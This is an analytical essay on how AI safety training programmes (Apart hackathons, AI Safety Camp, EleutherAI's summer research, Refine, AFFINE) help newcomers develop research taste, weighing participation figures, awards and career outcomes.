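*Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, the announcement of one Apart hackathon, gives the timetable. On Friday evening, participants hear a talk from an expert and split into teams. They start work 90 minutes later and submit their reports in the early hours of Monday, European time. Reviewers begin judging at once, and the awards ceremony is on Wednesday.

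Organisers usually set a broad topic, and the team first has to turn it into a question it can answer by Sunday. For example, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes four tracks for an event in April 2026, one of them on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Choosing a question within a track exercises strategic taste on a small scale. The rest of the weekend exercises tactical taste, as the team must decide which experiment to run first, whether a disappointing result means a bad idea or a bug, and when to stop experimenting and write.

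*Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, Montalvo et al., 2026) reports that many participants arrived expecting to build a product rather than do research. The organisers found this out through a three-hour practice run on the first day, early enough for mentors to redirect the teams. A group of beginners working alone might have built products all weekend without realising their mistake.

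Hackathons appeal to people learning research taste mainly because they allow many attempts. A person who entered one every month would choose a dozen questions a year, far more than full-length projects allow, and would hear within days what experienced people thought of each.

However, participants get a judge's score, given before anyone knows how the idea will turn out. Judges at the April event were to score each entry on novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. They can assess rigour and clarity from the report, but a score for impact is a forecast. Hackathon judges can see some results, so they are better placed to make that forecast than the experts in Si's study, whose scores for untried ideas predicted little. Still, two days of results rarely show whether a method will work on a larger model or whether anyone else will find it useful.

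A team that takes the judges' scores too seriously may learn what judges like. It may also learn to prefer questions that fit into a weekend, though many important questions take longer. These risks matter more to people who hope the hackathon will teach them which problems deserve years of work than to people who use it to practice narrowing a question, which every project requires.

### Finding researchers and training them

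Apart Research reported in November 2025 that more than 5,000 people had taken part in 45 hackathons and submitted 485 research reports. It had supported 105 fellows, with 22 peer-reviewed papers between them, and counted 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. (The totals for fellows and papers may be out of date, because Apart Research had given the same two numbers in mid-2025.)

There was about one report for every ten participants. If a typical team has three or four members, fewer than half of the participants submitted one. The rest may have enjoyed the talks and met useful people, but they got no assessment of their work on a question they had chosen.

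Most of the papers came from work done after the weekend. Promising teams can enter the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning a hackathon idea into a research proposal, and then the Fellowship, which lasts four to six months and provides mentors, project managers and computing time. Apart says it uses hackathons "to filter for talent" and deliberately designed the programme to admit many people and advance few. It told donors that $12,500 would pay for a hackathon for at least 300 people, or about $40 each, while supporting one person in the Fellowship costs about $5,000.

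So the 22 papers are not evidence that a weekend develops research taste. They could be evidence that the Fellowship does, but Apart chose the fellows because they had already produced good work. Apart also tries to attract experienced scientists and engineers. One of its success stories is an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics who joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, largely because of a hackathon in March 2024. The hackathon brought him to METR's attention, but he almost certainly already had most of the skills that made him worth hiring.

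Finding such people is valuable in a field with few senior researchers, who can then spend their time on those most likely to benefit. But a peer-led group needs to know whether taking part makes its members better researchers, and Apart's published measures don't address that. For example, *Six-month support for a Program Manager*, an early funding request from Apart Research, cites a recommendation score of 8.7 out of 10 and a 9.15% increase in participants' estimates of their chance of a career in AI safety.

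Apart could use the scores it already collects to test whether hackathons train judgment. If they do, people should score higher at their fifth event than at their first. The comparison would have to follow the same individuals, because people who do badly may not come back, and the judges shouldn't know who is new. To measure what the Studio adds, Apart could compare teams that narrowly got in with teams that narrowly missed out.

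### The Bogotá hub

Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon, held in June 2026, allows a rough comparison between groups with different amounts of mentoring. Some teams worked side by side at 17 local hubs in Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, while others took part remotely. Each team had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages, and Apart gave 13 of the 216 entries a prize or an honourable mention.

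Four of those 13 went to the hub in Bogotá, which had submitted only 11 entries. Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, organised the hub in six weeks and describes the process in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (2026). Most of his participants had never done AI safety research. Six visiting speakers also served as mentors, and three more people mentored online. Gelves believed no other hub had expert mentors available all weekend.

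His figures for each hub city allow a wider comparison. The last row is the total of 216 entries minus those from the hubs, so its percentile counts are approximate.

| Where the team worked | Entries | Prizes and honourable mentions | In the top 10% | In the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá hub | 11 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Mérida and Guadalajara, Mexico | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The other 14 hub cities | 104 | 3 | 6 | 23 |
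| Everywhere else | 87 | 6 | about 12 | about 13 |

Bogotá won four awards, well above the roughly one it would have won on average if awards had fallen at random. Apart divided the six prizes by region and reserved three for Latin America. Gelves lists at least 51 entries from Latin America, so Bogotá's 11 would have won up to 3 × 11 / 51, or 0.65, of those three prizes on average. Its share of the seven honourable mentions adds about 0.36. Ignoring the regional split gives a slightly lower estimate of 13 × 11 / 216, or about 0.7 awards.

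The rankings by score are a better measure because the regional split should not affect them. Six of Bogotá's 11 entries ranked in the top fifth, compared with about two expected by chance.

### Did the mentors make the difference?

Bogotá attracts attention because it did well, but one of 17 hubs was likely to do well. If every entry had a one in five chance of reaching the top fifth, a hub with 11 entries would place six or more there about 1.2% of the time. That figure would apply if Bogotá had been chosen before the event. The chance that at least one of 17 hubs would have a result that unusual is as high as 18%. Luck alone is therefore not a very good explanation, but we can't rule it out.

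Selection is a better explanation. The Bogotá hackathon had 179 applicants for about 40 places. Gelves asked each of them which specific problem they would work on and how they would begin, which was in effect a short test of research taste. He gave priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety and accepted about 60, of whom 33 came on Friday. Gelves says the answers predicted the quality of entries better than credentials did, though he gives no figures. He also thinks his list of distinguished judges and speakers did most to attract strong applicants, so even the experts may have helped mainly by changing who came.

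Three of Bogotá's four recognised entries were technical. One examined why AI agents obey requests that a chatbot would refuse, and two were about bias in language models. The fourth was a dataset and policy analysis of drone attacks by armed groups in Colombia. If mentoring had caused the success, we might expect more of these entries to be about governance, because the in-person mentors were strong on governance, while the best technical mentors were available only online. Technical teams told Gelves that they needed more support in the room. However, two of the speakers had built a test for bias in language models, so the two teams working on bias may have had good advice.

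The Mexican hubs are more direct evidence against the mentor explanation. AI Safety México reports six mentors and active support throughout the weekend, so Bogotá was not the only hub with mentor support, unless Gelves meant something stricter by "expert". It was certainly the same event, because both organisers name Apart's Global South hackathon and Gelves's table includes Mérida and Guadalajara. The table lists 14 entries from those two cities, and one reached the top fifth. That could easily be bad luck, since 14 average entries would do no better about 20% of the time. But AI Safety México counts 19 entries in all and says that only four reached the top half, when we would expect nine or ten. Nineteen average entries would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

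The Mexican organisers still believe that mentoring helped. They say it encouraged teams to keep refining their research questions instead of settling for demonstrations, and one mentor was impressed that teams could point out where their own solutions failed. They may be right, because the teams might have done even worse without mentors. None of the Mexican participants had research experience in AI safety, whereas two of the 13 people who answered Bogotá's pre-event survey had published in the field. Mexico's mentors had research experience from two universities, but not necessarily in AI safety. Mexico's results show only that a weekend with mentors is not enough to produce highly ranked work.

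Teams outside the hub cities won four of the six prizes, including one for a team working remotely from Cali, Colombia, and took about 12 of the top 22 places. The 16 hubs other than Bogotá together submitted more entries than these teams but took only six of those places. Perhaps experienced people saw less need to travel to a hub. Either way, teams did not need a mentor in the building to produce excellent entries.

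The scores may not be fully comparable either. Both Bogotá and the Mexican hubs recruited judges, and if judges tended to score entries from their own country, a lenient or harsh panel could have raised or lowered a whole hub's scores. The clearest test would be to randomly assign mentors to teams within one hub, so that teams with and without mentors came from the same applicant pool and faced the same judges.

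Nolte, Hayden and Herbsleb (2020), in *How to Support Newcomers in Scientific Hackathons*, looked more closely at how mentors behave, although they did not assign them by lot. They studied 11 students at a 24-hour event that aimed to interest newcomers in software for scientists. Each of three teams had one experienced mentor for the whole event. All three mentors arrived with a project in mind, but they used it in different ways:

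- **Team A's mentor** explained the background and let the students decide what to build. When they got stuck, the mentor pointed them to useful material without giving them the answer.
- **Team B's mentor** began by walking the students through prepared code, then saw that they were struggling and helped them to find an idea of their own.
- **Team C's mentor** was available only by video call and kept to the original plan, which the students never completed.

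Students in teams A and B said they had learned from the event and become more interested in the field. Team C's students were satisfied with their project but reported no gain in skill. Three teams are far too few to establish a cause, as Nolte and colleagues accept, and working remotely may have mattered more than keeping to the plan. But team A's students had an expert present to advise them and still got practice in making the main decisions themselves.

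### What happens to the projects

Teams that carried on after the weekend would eventually find out whether they had chosen a good question, but most teams don't carry on, at least in software. In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020) used public code histories to follow 592 projects from 73 hackathons held in spring 2018. Only 35% had any code changes after the event. By the sixth day, 17% were still active, and after five months, under 4% were, or about 21 projects.

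A larger study of student hackathons in the United States had similar results. Of 11,889 projects, only 7% had any activity six months later, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's summary of the study, *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021).

In the study by Nolte and colleagues, teams that won one of only a few prizes at a large event were more likely to keep working during the first week, but winning had no clear relationship with whether they were still working months later. Teams lasted longer if their members had varied skills that suited the project, or if they planned to find users or funding. A general intention to continue made no difference. Teams that made frequent changes in the first week were less likely to last, perhaps because they were polishing a demonstration.

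Hackathon participants' stated plans to continue their work are hard to interpret. In Bogotá, nine of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey after the event said they were continuing their project or starting related work, and another five intended to when they had the resources. In an earlier study of five hackathon teams, described in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019), about 70% of members intended to continue, but none of the original members helped take their projects forward. Two of the projects survived because other groups already working on something similar took them over.

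Code from a hackathon project can also outlast the project. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* examined 22,183 hackathon projects and found that other projects reused about a third of the pieces of code that teams wrote during the events. But people can reuse code because it is convenient, without caring about the idea behind it.

These studies cover software, mostly written by students, and research reports may be different because a team can finish a report in a weekend, while an app needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Dropping a project can also be good judgment, since a team that finds its idea is weak after two days should probably move on. Code changes don't show which teams did this and which abandoned a promising idea because term had started.

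Both kinds of team stop before finding out whether the judges were right, which is a problem for learning strategic taste. Volunteer projects that run for months give members more chance to find out. A group that prefers weekends could use Olah's exercise of watching other people try one's ideas, which would also show the group how much to trust the judges.

Researchers have done little to test advice of this kind. Falk and colleagues found more than 2,600 publications on hackathons, but they describe the field as split into groups that seldom work together. Most of what they report about organising an event comes from experience and anecdote. They also cite an earlier review's call for studies that follow hackathons over time. In AI safety, such a study could start with the 485 reports that Apart had collected by November 2025 and compare the judges' original scores with what later became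 of each idea.

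## Volunteer research teams led by juniors

A three-month project gives a team time to discover that its first idea was wrong and try another. Several volunteer programmes offer such projects to people with little research experience, who usually work online, part-time and unpaid. Team leaders may be only a year or two ahead of the other members. AI Safety Camp, one of the longest-running of these programmes, has tried three ways of choosing what its teams work on.

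### From participants' topics to project leads

Linda Linsefors began planning the camp in late 2017, when she was looking for other people to do AI safety research with. She and the other organisers also wanted to get round the shortage of experts who could train newcomers. The first camp, held in Gran Canaria in April 2018, had no teachers. Thirty-two people applied and 21 took part. The participants proposed topics in advance, formed five teams around the most popular ones, prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days.

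The first camp was therefore much closer to a peer-led group than DTR or the Bogotá hub. The organisers hoped that senior researchers would advise the teams, but many were slow to reply. The organisers could write to them after teams had chosen their topics and risk not getting an answer in time, or write earlier and approach many people who knew little about the final topics. Some teams got comments on their proposals from senior researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and Stuart Armstrong.

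Topics were selected mainly by popularity, so one that appealed to only one person had little chance of getting a team, however good it was. A group of five studying human irrationality discovered only after forming that one of its topics was too small for five people, and it split in two. But the team working on bounded rationality won funding from Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, so at least one of the participants' choices impressed an expert.

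Over the next few years, the camp admitted people who had spent less time thinking about which problems to work on, and it found a suitable mentor for at most a few teams each time. An independent alignment researcher interviewed participants and mentors from this period for *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. Participants had enjoyed working in a group on projects that excited them, but most had got surprisingly little from their mentors. Unless a mentor put in a lot of time, the team made the decisions, and the mentor gave occasional advice and proofread the final report.

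These teams had plenty of opportunity to exercise their own judgment, but only about a hundred hours to do it. Participants admitted that they were less ambitious than they could have been, partly because the camp was short and they wanted to finish something they were proud of. Some also chose poor projects and ran into trouble. The interviewer suspected that this was why the camp changed its format in 2022.

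That year, mentors supplied the problems and participants applied to work on them. Juniors therefore needed less strategic taste, since they only had to choose among problems that more experienced people had already picked. However, Remmelt Ellen, the camp's coordinator, reported that at least half the teams ended up exploring a different angle from the one their mentor had planned. They may have found something better, or the original plan may have been impractical. About three mentors felt a little negative about the arrangement, and another three felt somewhat or very positive.

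Since 2023, the camp has instead recruited research leads, now called project leads, who propose and run a project. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*, the call for the 2026 camp, is open to anyone who is at least a year into a PhD or has completed a research programme or internship in AI safety. Many leads are therefore near-peers of their team members. Leads must spend at least ten hours a week on the project, and they may use someone else's idea as long as they understand it and know why they want to work on it.

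The organiser whose interests are closest to the proposal helps the lead improve it, and previous leads and a few others may also comment. Everyone who applies on time gets at least one call. The organisers then judge the revised proposal. This gives juniors good practice in strategic taste, because they have to commit to a problem, answer objections and change the plan before a team spends three months on it.

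Most participants don't get to practice choosing a problem. The 2024 camp started with about 130 people on 26 projects, so only about one in five had chosen their project's problem. The rest read the accepted plans and applied to the ones they liked. That took some judgment, but someone else had already narrowed the options to a few dozen.

The format needs few senior mentors, but it still needs people who can criticise a research plan. *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* reports that the 2024 camp had two staff and, by its end, a record 159 participants. It describes individual feedback on proposals as the biggest bottleneck. A shortage of reviewers is probably easier to manage than a shortage of mentors, since reviewing a project takes a few hours in total, while mentoring it takes a few hours every week.

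### What happens to weak proposals

Linsefors explains on the fundraising page for AI Safety Camp's 11th edition that the camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so projects don't compete with one another. The project lead must have a plausible account of how the work could reduce risks from AI. The organisers reject projects they think would do harm, including by making AI systems more capable. They try to improve a weak but harmless proposal, and may accept it even if they don't consider it a priority.

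Linsefors defends the low bar partly by arguing that people disagree about which projects are weak. She isn't surprised when someone thinks most of the projects on the list are not that great, but she expects another person to pick out different ones. The disagreements among researchers in TASTE support this claim to some extent. She also argues that many people will learn more from a mediocre project than from being left to themselves.

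Chris Leong, who took part in AI Safety Camp in 2020 and later led a project, would like the camp to filter projects more strictly. He thinks the organisers expect too much of newcomers when they leave them to decide which directions are worth pursuing. He argues that participants would learn to think better about impact if every project needed a strong account of its impact. Linsefors replied that the camp already requires an account that makes sense, so the two seem to disagree mainly about how strong it should be. The organisers may be moving towards Leong's position. In their appeal for the 12th edition, they plan to examine the assumptions behind each proposal more rigorously, so that participants develop "stronger research intuitions".

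Leong's project suggests that juniors can help a lead choose a direction. He had intended to study how to build wise AI advisers by imitation learning, in which a system learns from examples of behaviour to copy. During the camp he decided to study wise AI advisers more generally, and to encourage other people to work on them instead of relying on his own research. He says team members found useful reading he would have missed and had ideas he would never have considered. It is too early to know whether the broader direction is better, but he was able to argue with his team while he could still change his plans.

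### The Arb Research assessment

In 2024, the consultancy Arb Research estimated how many new AI safety researchers the camp had produced. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and both of Arb's directors were alumni, but the main investigator, Sam Holton, had no connection with the camp. Holton looked up the publications of 101 participants in camps 4 to 6, held online between 2020 and 2022. Twenty-one had published in AI or AI safety for the first time afterwards, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Holton then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

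From this he estimated that a similar camp would turn 5% to 10% of its participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The cost per researcher then depends on the budget. For a camp of 100 people, it would be:

| Budget | If 5% become researchers | If 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 uses the two middle figures. The smaller budget is close to what the organisers quoted for a minimal camp, with no support for teams once they started. Such a camp might well convert fewer people.

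The conversion rate is uncertain too. With eight people out of 101, sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 4% and 15%. Arb also had no comparison group. People who apply to a research camp already want to do research, and some of the eight might have published without it. Holton asked alumni about this in a survey, and four of the 24 who replied, including Arb co-founder Gavin Leech, said the camp had been pivotal. If the camp wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be four out of 249, or 1.6%.

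Arb did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research, because it considered the value of AI safety work too hard to assess. A first publication shows that someone has started doing research, but a supervisor may have chosen the problem. The figures also combine two formats, since participants chose the topics in camps 4 and 5 and mentors chose them in camp 6. None of the 101 people had worked under the project leads who now run the teams.

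The camp was short of money when Arb published its estimate, and potential donors argued about how much weight to give it. One critic said that a few researchers produce most of a field's valuable work, so it would be better to measure the value of alumni's later work than to count alumni. The critic also pointed out that only two of the eight papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later. The organisers answered that the list covered only work from the camp itself, and that most of the camp's value came from what people learned.

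An evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported earlier camps, found almost none of the research directions planned for the 2023 camp exciting and thought the leads were much weaker than in previous years. The evaluator considered funding only the few promising teams but recommended against a grant. A donor who had attended the 2022 camp looked briefly at the 2024 projects and thought they seemed no worse on average than those of his own year. This surprised him, because established mentors had proposed the 2022 projects.

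The grants that projects won after the camp roughly indicate which ones outsiders thought worth continuing. AI Safety Camp lists grants worth about $1.4 million to 11 projects, but three of these received more than four-fifths of the money. The largest total, $594,000, went to a 2023 project that drafted text for European AI safety standards, whose lead already sat on the committee writing them. The next largest, $305,000, went to a project on whether advanced AI can be controlled at all, led by Ellen, the camp's coordinator. The third, Modelling Cooperation, received $240,000 and came from a camp where participants had chosen the topics. Juniors' choices have sometimes attracted substantial funding, but most of the money went to projects led by more experienced people.

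### Results from the 2025 camp and plans for 2026

*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025) collects the teams' own summaries of the camp, which ran from January to April 2025. One team tested whether linear probes, simple classifiers of a language model's internal activity, could detect deception. The probes did about as well as another language model that judged the text. The team submitted this result to a workshop after about six weeks, and Apollo Research, an established AI safety organisation, reported a similar finding around the same time.

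This is an unusually quick version of Olah's exercise of watching other people try one's ideas. The team learned that professionals had thought the same question worth their time and had reached a similar answer. This doesn't prove the question was important, but newcomers rarely get even this much evidence about their choice of problem within a few months.

Other teams had less to report. One group studied the errors made by sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. It got stuck while training a related tool, and another of its experiments was inconclusive, so it described a possible next experiment. A team comparing recordings of human brain activity with activity inside the language model GPT-2 found small correlations that need further checking. A team of 23 had preliminary results on how AI models process numerical data.

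Teams published disappointing results, which is useful, but these are their own accounts, without scores from outside reviewers. Readers cannot easily tell whether a project disappointed because the question was poor or because three months of part-time work was too short.

Some leads were not juniors. Abram Demski, an experienced researcher in the theory of AI agents, gave his team weekly lectures and met individually with each of the four members most weeks. Two of them became coauthors of his paper. Their success came from the same camp, but it is better evidence for apprenticeship than for teams led by near-peers.

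*AI Safety Camp 11* describes the 2026 camp's projects before they began. Several leads made checkable predictions. One expected that AI models supervising one another in hierarchies or in parallel would offer a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than a simple pair. Another hoped to gain 1,000 subscribers for a new YouTube channel about AI risk. If the leads went back to these predictions a year later, they and the organisers who had reviewed their plans would get some of the slow feedback that strategic taste requires.

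### Open research communities

EleutherAI, an open research community that works largely through an online chat server, avoids weak proposals by asking established researchers to supply projects. Many people without research experience had been joining the server wanting to help, but the community had no good way to get them started. In August 2025 it ran its first Summer of Open AI Research, with 12 projects from researchers at EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, Apart Research and elsewhere.

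The organisers had no budget. They expected about 100 applications, received more than 500 and accepted 142 people, of whom 99 (70%) were still active at the end. Two projects stopped after the first week, and the others continued to the end. At least four papers reached conference workshops, on subjects ranging from software that continues a piece of piano music to the difficulty some AI models have with spatial relations. Most of the participants involved had never published.

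Experienced researchers had chosen the problems before any newcomer saw them. Little work was also lost when two projects were dropped after a week, although they may have been dropped for lack of people rather than because the ideas were weak. Participants could practise tactical taste, and one said that working with experienced mentors had taught him to read papers critically and design experiments systematically. He could have asked the mentors which projects they had rejected and why, to learn strategic taste as well.

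ML Collective leaves the choice of problem to the researcher. Rosanne Liu and Jason Yosinski founded the non-profit in 2020 for machine learning researchers who have no laboratory or want collaborators outside their own. Members can present ideas or unfinished work to the group and look for people to work with. The audience questions weak ideas, and the presenter then decides whether to change, drop or continue them.

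Presenting at a meeting could give junior researchers some of the contacts that the doctoral students in Waldinger's study lacked, especially if the presentation leads to joint work. The comments are more useful if someone at the meeting knows the field well enough to warn the presenter that other groups have already tried the idea.

### Research guides instead of mentors

When senior researchers have too little time to advise everyone, a programme could write their advice down once and share it. AI Plans, a volunteer-run group, tried this in summer 2025 with the Moonshot Alignment Program. The five-week, part-time programme aimed to find ways to give AI systems the right values that would still work for systems far more capable than people. The organisers interviewed senior researchers and used the interviews to write a guide for each research track.

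*Sponsorships*, a set of AI Plans' working notes, argues that the guides freed the programme from being limited by the number of available mentors and by the mentors' assumptions about which research is worth exploring. The second point deserves some weight, since Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders brought new ideas to a subfield after its star had died. But a guide based on interviews with senior researchers will contain many of the same assumptions. The notes also include a draft invitation that says places are limited by the number of mentors, and the public announcement, *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, gives the same reason.

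According to the announcement, applicants would answer 15 timed multiple-choice questions on the subjects they had picked. Those who qualified would form teams, choose one of four main tracks or propose something original, and submit a plan. AI Plans promised feedback to the first 100 teams and intended to assess both the initial quality of each plan and how much it improved. A weak idea would therefore get a second chance, as it does at AI Safety Camp. Improvement is a reasonable sign that a team can learn from criticism, though a team that starts with a good plan has less room to improve.

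The programme attracted 298 sign-ups but went badly. AI Plans had guaranteed personal feedback to the first 300 applicants, and this took so long that the programme started two weeks late. Even at 15 minutes each, 300 replies would take 75 hours. The guides were also not ready in time, and the organiser later blamed their own disorganisation.

*Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser's account of what went wrong, reports that the guides were much harder to write than expected, even for the more technical members of the team. The writers had to read a great deal and learn a lot of mathematics before they understood the research well enough to summarise it. The account also mentions people who were unlikely to produce useful theory in five weeks because they knew too little mathematics and had no other relevant background to make up for it. A guide would not have fixed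 this in that time.

The guides were hard to write, as Polanyi would have expected. Like the go-between in Collins's laser study, their writers were passing on advice about research they were still learning to understand. Because the guides were late, the programme did not fairly test whether a good guide can replace some of a mentor's work. Writing a guide evidently takes much of the expertise it is meant to replace, but later groups can reuse a finished one with almost no extra work.

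## Refine and AFFINE: training people to set their own agendas

AI Plans hoped that written guides would free newcomers from their mentors' assumptions. In 2022, Adam Shimi had tried to do the same with a different kind of mentor. He led a team at Conjecture, an AI alignment company in London, that used the history and philosophy of science to study how alignment research progresses. His three-month programme, Refine, was for people who wanted to develop their own research agendas. An agenda combines a view of what the central problem is with a series of projects for solving it, so setting one takes more strategic taste than choosing a single project.

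### Shimi's argument against early mentoring

Refine was for conceptual researchers, who work out what alignment requires and how it could fail, mostly by reasoning rather than experiment. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi wrote that no existing approach seemed likely to solve the whole problem. He also thought the history of science showed that answers to hard questions often come from combining many people's partial results. So he wanted many more approaches, even if most turned out to be wrong in useful ways.

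In his view, training programmes made this harder because almost all of them relied on mentoring by established researchers. Along with skills, newcomers picked up what he called "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem is. A student whose mentor sees alignment as a matter of detecting deception inside a neural network may become very good at building detectors without ever asking whether deception is the right thing to look for. Azoulay and colleagues found that a star's reputation can keep outsiders from entering a subfield, whereas Shimi worried about what happens to people after they enter.

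Shimi didn't think newcomers would do better alone. Most knew nobody who could comment on their ideas, and even established researchers got little feedback on the field's main online forum. He also complained of false beliefs, such as that a beginner must know all the earlier literature or have a background in machine learning.

Shimi offered no data for the claim that mentoring narrows research, and other evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that protégés did better when they moved away from their mentor's topics, so having a mentor evidently doesn't prevent people from doing so. Shimi cited the 2022 AI Safety Camp, which he had been involved with, as a programme that steered people towards existing ideas, yet at least half of that year's teams departed from their mentor's angle. But people can change their topic or angle and still keep their mentor's understanding of the problem.

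### One generalist mentor for five people

Shimi's alternative was a "generalist mentor" who could see merits and faults in almost any approach and had no topic of their own to promote. He filled this role himself. He chose participants first for resourcefulness, second for access to unusual ideas, and third for an understanding of alignment. Five people took part from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London, and received a stipend and expenses. Two had already been deeply involved in the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. One of the five was Linda Linsefors, who had started AI Safety Camp.

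The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science and ways of thinking about alignment. Over the other ten, each participant repeatedly developed an idea and discussed it with Shimi. They looked at what the idea assumed, where it failed, and whether the failure was interesting. If the discussion raised promising questions, the participant pursued them. Otherwise, the participant wrote up what they had learned and started on a new idea.

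This is a sensible way to practise strategic taste, because a person can work through several ideas in ten weeks and has to decide whether to continue with each one. Olah's rating exercise has the same advantage and the same weakness. In both, participants learn what an experienced person thinks of each idea but not how it would have turned out.

Shimi also arranged for five established outside researchers to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

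### None out of five

Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, which Shimi wrote a few weeks after the programme ended, scores the programme 0 out of 5 on its original goal. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still working on an agenda. A fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building (work that brings in or supports other researchers), and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

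Shimi also saw gains. The participants had published about 25 posts on the field's main forum, become more productive and met many other researchers. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than whatever they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end, though he adds that some had already been working on alignment and that other researchers' comments were negative. He doesn't say how many of the five judges were excited by the research.

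He explains that he did too little to aim for such a demanding goal, starting with recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that supply many alignment researchers. The applicants were therefore alike in many ways, and Refine was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist.

He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who wanted to start conceptual work immediately, could cope with the emotional and financial strain of working independently, generated their own ideas, and could make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the five did well on these traits, but each fell short on at least one.

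Finally, Shimi thought the programme should have done more at the start to help participants build a detailed model of the alignment problem. He had spent much of the time on two concepts of his own and on commenting on ideas. In hindsight, he would have begun with a quick tour of existing research and had participants look for as many holes as possible in current accounts of the problem. They eventually reached a deep understanding, but until then he had to work hard to see how their ideas related to alignment at all. *Refine* (Bloom, 2022) lists posts from the programme, including one by participant Chin Ze Shen titled "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time".

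### Would more mentors have helped?

A reader of Shimi's retrospective contrasted Refine with MATS, where every participant had a mentor. Refine had only five participants, too few to show that it failed because they lacked mentors. If one person in ten would produce a radically new agenda even with an ideal mentor, a group of five would produce none 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Even at a rate of one in three, the group would produce none 13% of the time. Shimi knew of no comparable figures for MATS or similar programmes, though he guessed that the MATS organisers might have some.

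Refine was not a peer-led group either. Its participants had no assigned specialist, but they had ten weeks of criticism from someone who led a research team, and they talked to many other researchers.

Two of Shimi's three explanations, recruitment and selection, concern who came to Refine rather than who taught them. A mentor who knew the existing research might have helped with the third by telling newcomers within minutes that an idea missed the point. Participants would probably have started useful work sooner, but if Shimi is right about mentoring, they would have been even less likely to produce something radically different.

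The two participants with research ideas fit Shimi's own argument less well. Neither had a specialist mentor at Refine, yet both ended up fairly close to established approaches. They may have absorbed the field's assumptions before they arrived, but Refine also had ways of passing those assumptions on without mentors. Before the programme, participants read five posts by well-known alignment researchers, including Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth, who were also two of the five judges. Someone who has read the judges' views and hopes for their approval can be steered in a familiar direction without a mentor. A peer-led group that learns the subject from the same posts would be open to the same influence.

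Shimi came to doubt the goal of training people to invent new agendas, because it left the hardest question, what it would take to solve alignment, to others. He had ideas about that question and thought most field-builders he knew were better at training than he was, so he closed Refine after one cohort.

### What the five did next

Shimi gave his verdict within weeks, but feedback on strategic taste takes months or years. MATS made a similar point in 2024, in reply to calls for it to support more new agendas. It said that researchers who open up new directions take a long time to develop, and that newcomers to theoretical work can find few mentors, jobs or funders in the meantime. Four years on, the five participants' careers look better than one would expect from 0 out of 5.

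Tamsin Leake did set her own agenda. In *Orthogonal*, she announced a non-profit of the same name to work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Its main project is her proposal for giving an AI system a precisely defined goal that would remain safe however capable the system became. This is the kind of outcome Refine wanted, though founding an organisation doesn't show that her agenda is good.

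Chin Ze Shen had worked as an oil and gas engineer for more than a decade. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chin Ze Shen*, he explored at Refine what AI safety could learn from engineering safety. He then helped found the AI Standards Lab, which turns research into text for technical standards, and he studies how well existing standards reduce the risks of advanced AI. He is perhaps the clearest case of someone who brought an unusual perspective to Refine and kept it, although it led him away from conceptual research and into governance.

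Bricman, another participant, has worked on a way to test AI systems for hazardous knowledge without publishing the correct answers. Linsefors continued to help run AI Safety Camp. Gietelink Oldenziel, the fifth participant, has announced a series of conferences on alignment theory, a new journal, and training programmes from an organisation called Iliad. Iliad's *Announcing* describes a month of taught coursework and a separate fellowship with three months of mentored research. So at least one participant in Shimi's alternative to specialist mentoring has since promoted a programme that relies on mentors.

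It is hard to know how much of this to credit to Refine, because Shimi chose the participants for their resourcefulness, some were already established, and nobody tracked what happened to the applicants he turned down.

### A month with no required output

AFFINE is a more recent attempt to train people to set their own agendas. Mateusz Bagiński created it and now runs it with two people from Orthogonal, Leake's organisation. From 28 April to 28 May 2026, it brought 30 people to a chateau in the Czech countryside to study the alignment of superintelligent AI. Most participants had a scientific or technical background, but their knowledge of alignment varied.

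The organisers see alignment as a field whose main problems still haven't been stated properly. Most training programmes expect results within months, and AFFINE argues that the only reliable way to produce them that fast is to accept somebody else's framing of the problem, so promising newcomers end up on questions that are easier to answer but less important. AFFINE adds that AI systems are getting very good at well-specified problems, such as coding and technical mathematics, so future research will depend on people who can find the right questions. That is a reason to value strategic taste, but it doesn't show that a month of peer teaching develops it.

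AFFINE argues that conventional mentoring can't reach many people because there are too few good mentors, and that it doesn't encourage the initiative people need to set a field's direction. Alignment clearly has too few good mentors, but whether mentoring encourages initiative depends on the mentor. In Feldon's interviews, the doctoral students with the strongest research skills had advisers who expected them to work out an answer before asking for one.

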